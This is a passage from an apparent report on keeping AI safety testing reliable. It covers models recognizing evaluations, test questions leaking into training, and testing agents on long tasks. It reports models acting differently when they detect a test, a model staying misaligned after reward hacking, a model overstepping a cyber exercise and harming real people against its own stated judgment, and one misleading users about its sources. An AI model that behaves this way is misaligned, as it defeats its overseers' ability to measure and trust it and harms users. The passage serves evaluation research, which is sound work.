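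Williams and colleagues made the comparison with real use for GPT-5.2. They measured awareness in three ways, using a mixture of public and private tests:

| Measure | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
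| The model's reasoning discusses how people oversee or grade it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row measures what the model can recognize when asked, so it probably exceeds what the model notices unprompted. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py." Some of the mistakes were reasonable, because real users also test chatbots and ask for help with schoolwork.

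Newer models appear to be better at recognizing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is random guessing. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

#### How much awareness changes behavior

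Recognizing a test often makes little difference to what a model does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. With no introduction, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Compliance fell by nearly the same amount when the introduction said the situation was real (to 12.2%) as when it said a grader would assess the answer (to 13.2%). Across all the introductions and models, only 21 of 140 differences from the original wording were statistically significant.

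Some of those differences were large. One model complied about 30 points more often when the request described a hypothetical situation, while others complied up to 44 points less often when the text described the situation as real or mentioned a grader. Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's skill at recognizing tests did not reliably predict most of the other effects they measured, so a tester cannot correct a score just by measuring that skill.

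Kaplan found no sign that awareness of being tested had distorted the measurements of drift, but does not rule it out. Responses to the probes that looked most like tests drifted no less than responses to the others.

These reassuring results come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that open reasoning models sometimes did change their behavior when they detected a test. They either performed better or, because nothing real seemed to be at stake, complied more readily with harmful requests. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use.

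Anthropic used tools that read the internal state of Mythos 5.2, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Awareness of the test might have slightly changed the wording of a reply, or it might have led to a refusal that a real user would not have received.

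#### What awareness does to a constancy test

If awareness distorted every reading by the same amount, it would cancel out when a tester compared one reading with another, much like an AI judge's fixed bias. A simple model shows why this may not happen:

score = a × R<sub>T</sub> + (1 − a) × R<sub>U</sub>

Here a is the share of probes that the model recognizes as tests, R<sub>T</sub> is its refusal rate when it recognizes one, and R<sub>U</sub> is its refusal rate when it does not, which is assumed to equal its refusal rate in real use. Suppose the old version recognizes half of the probes and refuses 98% of those and 90% of the rest. Its score is 94%.

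If R<sub>U</sub> then falls from 90% to 80% and nothing else changes, the score falls to 89%, so the panel shows only half of the decline. If the new version also recognizes 90% of the probes, the score rises to 96.2%, even though the model has become worse in real use. These numbers are illustrative. In many models R<sub>T</sub> and R<sub>U</sub> may be almost equal, and the problem then disappears, but the tester cannot assume this.

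One response is to measure test awareness at every run and chart it beside the score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this check in which a developer compared how often its model mentioned a test during safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in the evaluation that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A provider could treat a widening gap between the two rates as a fault in the panel and replace the questions.

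This check misses awareness that the model does not put into words, as the Beam report acknowledges. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished tests from ordinary prompts. But an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the correlation between the internal and written signals never exceeded 0.19. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

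Making the probes more realistic helps more. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations, while a new model would have to continue its predecessor's. Li and colleagues found that some models' conversations look more like tests than others', whichever model is judging, and that regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove this difference. A provider should therefore recheck the realism of its panel for each new model.

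A provider can also adjust a model's activations to try to make it behave in a test as it does with real users. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. The method requires access to the weights, and it is harder to know whether it has worked on a model that nobody trained to behave differently.

Finally, a tester can treat passes and failures differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. A failed probe then leads to action as usual, while a pass counts for less if the model recognized the test. This prevents people from dismissing failures because the model knew it was being tested, but it does not reveal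 the failures that would have occurred if the model had not recognized the test.

### Questions that age and leak

Some users search for requests that a model's safeguards miss, whereas nobody searches for a kind of patient on whom a linac's beam will fail. The illustrative schedule's monthly test of new attacks addresses this, but its results cannot be compared from month to month because the attacks change.

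Ordinary questions also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Part of the gap may reflect who volunteered their conversations rather than how old the conversations were. Still, material that was at least a year old remained useful, so a provider does not need to replace its whole panel every month.

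The panel's questions can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then learn the right answers to them without becoming safer in general. Even without a leak, a panel that resembles the safety training can give a misleadingly good score. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training with chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

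Secret questions are harder to train on, but the provider receives every question that an outside tester sends through its API. The tester can ask for a contract that forbids the provider from training on the questions, or use each question only a few times. Secrecy also does not make a test look like real use. GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's private tests as tests about as easily as the public ones.

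The usual remedy is to replace some questions regularly, which makes the scores harder to compare. Suppose that a snapshot refuses 95% of the requests in an old set of 2,000 and 92% of those in a new set. The model is the same, so either the new set is harder or the difference is due to chance. If the tester runs both sets on the same snapshot before retiring the old one, the 3-point difference can be used to correct scores on the new set.

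With 2,000 requests in each set, the correction's own error has a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points. These errors accumulate with each replacement, and after 12 monthly replacements the standard deviation could reach 2.7 points, above the monthly panel's 2-point tolerance. The correction also assumes that the new set is harder for every model by the same amount, but it might be easier for a later model.

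A provider can avoid this accumulation by keeping the old model instead of the old questions. Weights do not wear out, so the provider can store the snapshot that passed the full tests before release, together with its configuration. Each month it gives fresh questions to both the stored system and the current one. If the stored system refuses 93% and the current one 89%, the current one has worsened on those questions, however hard they are. A hospital cannot do this with a linac because it cannot keep a second machine in its original condition.

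Some questions should still stay the same, because they can reveal whether test questions have leaked into training. Suppose the stored system refuses 95% of both the old and the fresh questions, while the current system refuses 99% of the old ones and 95% of the fresh ones. The current system has improved only on the old questions, which suggests that its training included them or something similar.

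Running two systems doubles the cost of each test, but that cost is small for an automatic panel. Customers can use the method only while the provider still offers the old snapshot. The comparison also misses new attacks that work equally well on both systems, so the provider needs an absolute limit for those.

### Agents and long tasks

Most of the illustrative panels consist of one request and one answer, but an agent may take hundreds of tool actions before it finishes a task, and each action changes the situation for the next.

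A model's statements about an action can be a poor guide to whether it will take that action. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. Järviniemi and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a panel that only asked the question would have recorded the right answer and missed the behavior.

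The number of steps also matters. If an agent takes 300 actions in a task and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong, about 3% of tasks will include a serious mistake. A panel of 200 single actions would have only a 2% chance of containing one. If the mistakes were independent, running 30,000 short probes would give a tester a 95% chance of finding at least one. But some mistakes depend on what happened earlier in the task. In 2026, for example, Claude Code deleted reasoning only in sessions that users resumed after an idle hour, and no number of short probes would have revealed it.

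One remedy is to test complete tasks, as the schedule does after every change. These tests are expensive, so fewer will be run and the results will be less precise. With 43 runs and a failure rate of 21%, as in AISI's exercise, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%. If a tester ran another 43 after an update, the true failure rate would have to rise to about 48% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Complete tasks are therefore better for finding failures than for tracking small changes in how often they occur.

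These tests also need a safe place to run. A realistic test gives the agent working tools, and the agent can do real damage with them, as AISI's exercise showed. A sealed environment is safer, but the agent may behave differently in it because files are missing or services do not respond.

Williams and colleagues tried to get around this by having another AI model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only versions of online services. To measure realism, they showed an AI judge a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids. When it had all of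 them, the figure rose to 49.5%, about as often as if the judge were guessing.

When GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions in this way, its rates of misbehavior were similar to those in real use. The result is encouraging for coding, where the provider can store the state of the files. It is weaker evidence about agents that negotiate with people over several weeks or carry memories from one task to the next, because a simulator would also have to reproduce the people and events involved. A provider can still reduce the risk from such agents by limiting what they are allowed to do and monitoring their actions, neither of which requires predicting the situation.

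### Stable readings from a bad start

A system can match its baseline every day and still be unsafe, as the August version of ChatGPT-5 would have done. For a linac, the yearly comparison with a national dose standard guards against this. Outside evaluators can do something similar for a model, although two competent evaluators might disagree about which answers are correct.

The list of failures may also be incomplete, as it was for the Therac-25, and an unlisted failure has no RPN. A linac has a limited number of parts that can fail, but a new version of a model can misbehave in a way that nobody has seen before.

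Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no category for it. Scores for refusals, accuracy and flattery could have stayed at baseline while the model misled users about where its answers came from.

Testers can search for failures without listing them first. As part of their simulation, Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit that looked for unfamiliar misbehavior in the new model's answers. They applied it to GPT-5.1 after the fact and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would reach 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and an audit of real conversations after the release found none.

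This is the best available reply to the problem of unlisted failures, but the evidence for it comes from one fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about. The threshold could also still allow a great deal of harm, since a behavior just below 0.003% would occur nearly 300 times a day in a service with 10 million daily requests. An AI auditor may also overlook misbehavior that its instructions do not lead it to consider wrong.

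Some failures will show up only through their effects on people. Rao and colleagues point out that tests before release mostly run in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. The experts they consulted repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Each confirmed incident should add a question to the panel, and the provider should run that question on both the stored baseline system and the current one. If both fail, the fault was there from the start, and every earlier "no change" result was correct but gave no protection against it.
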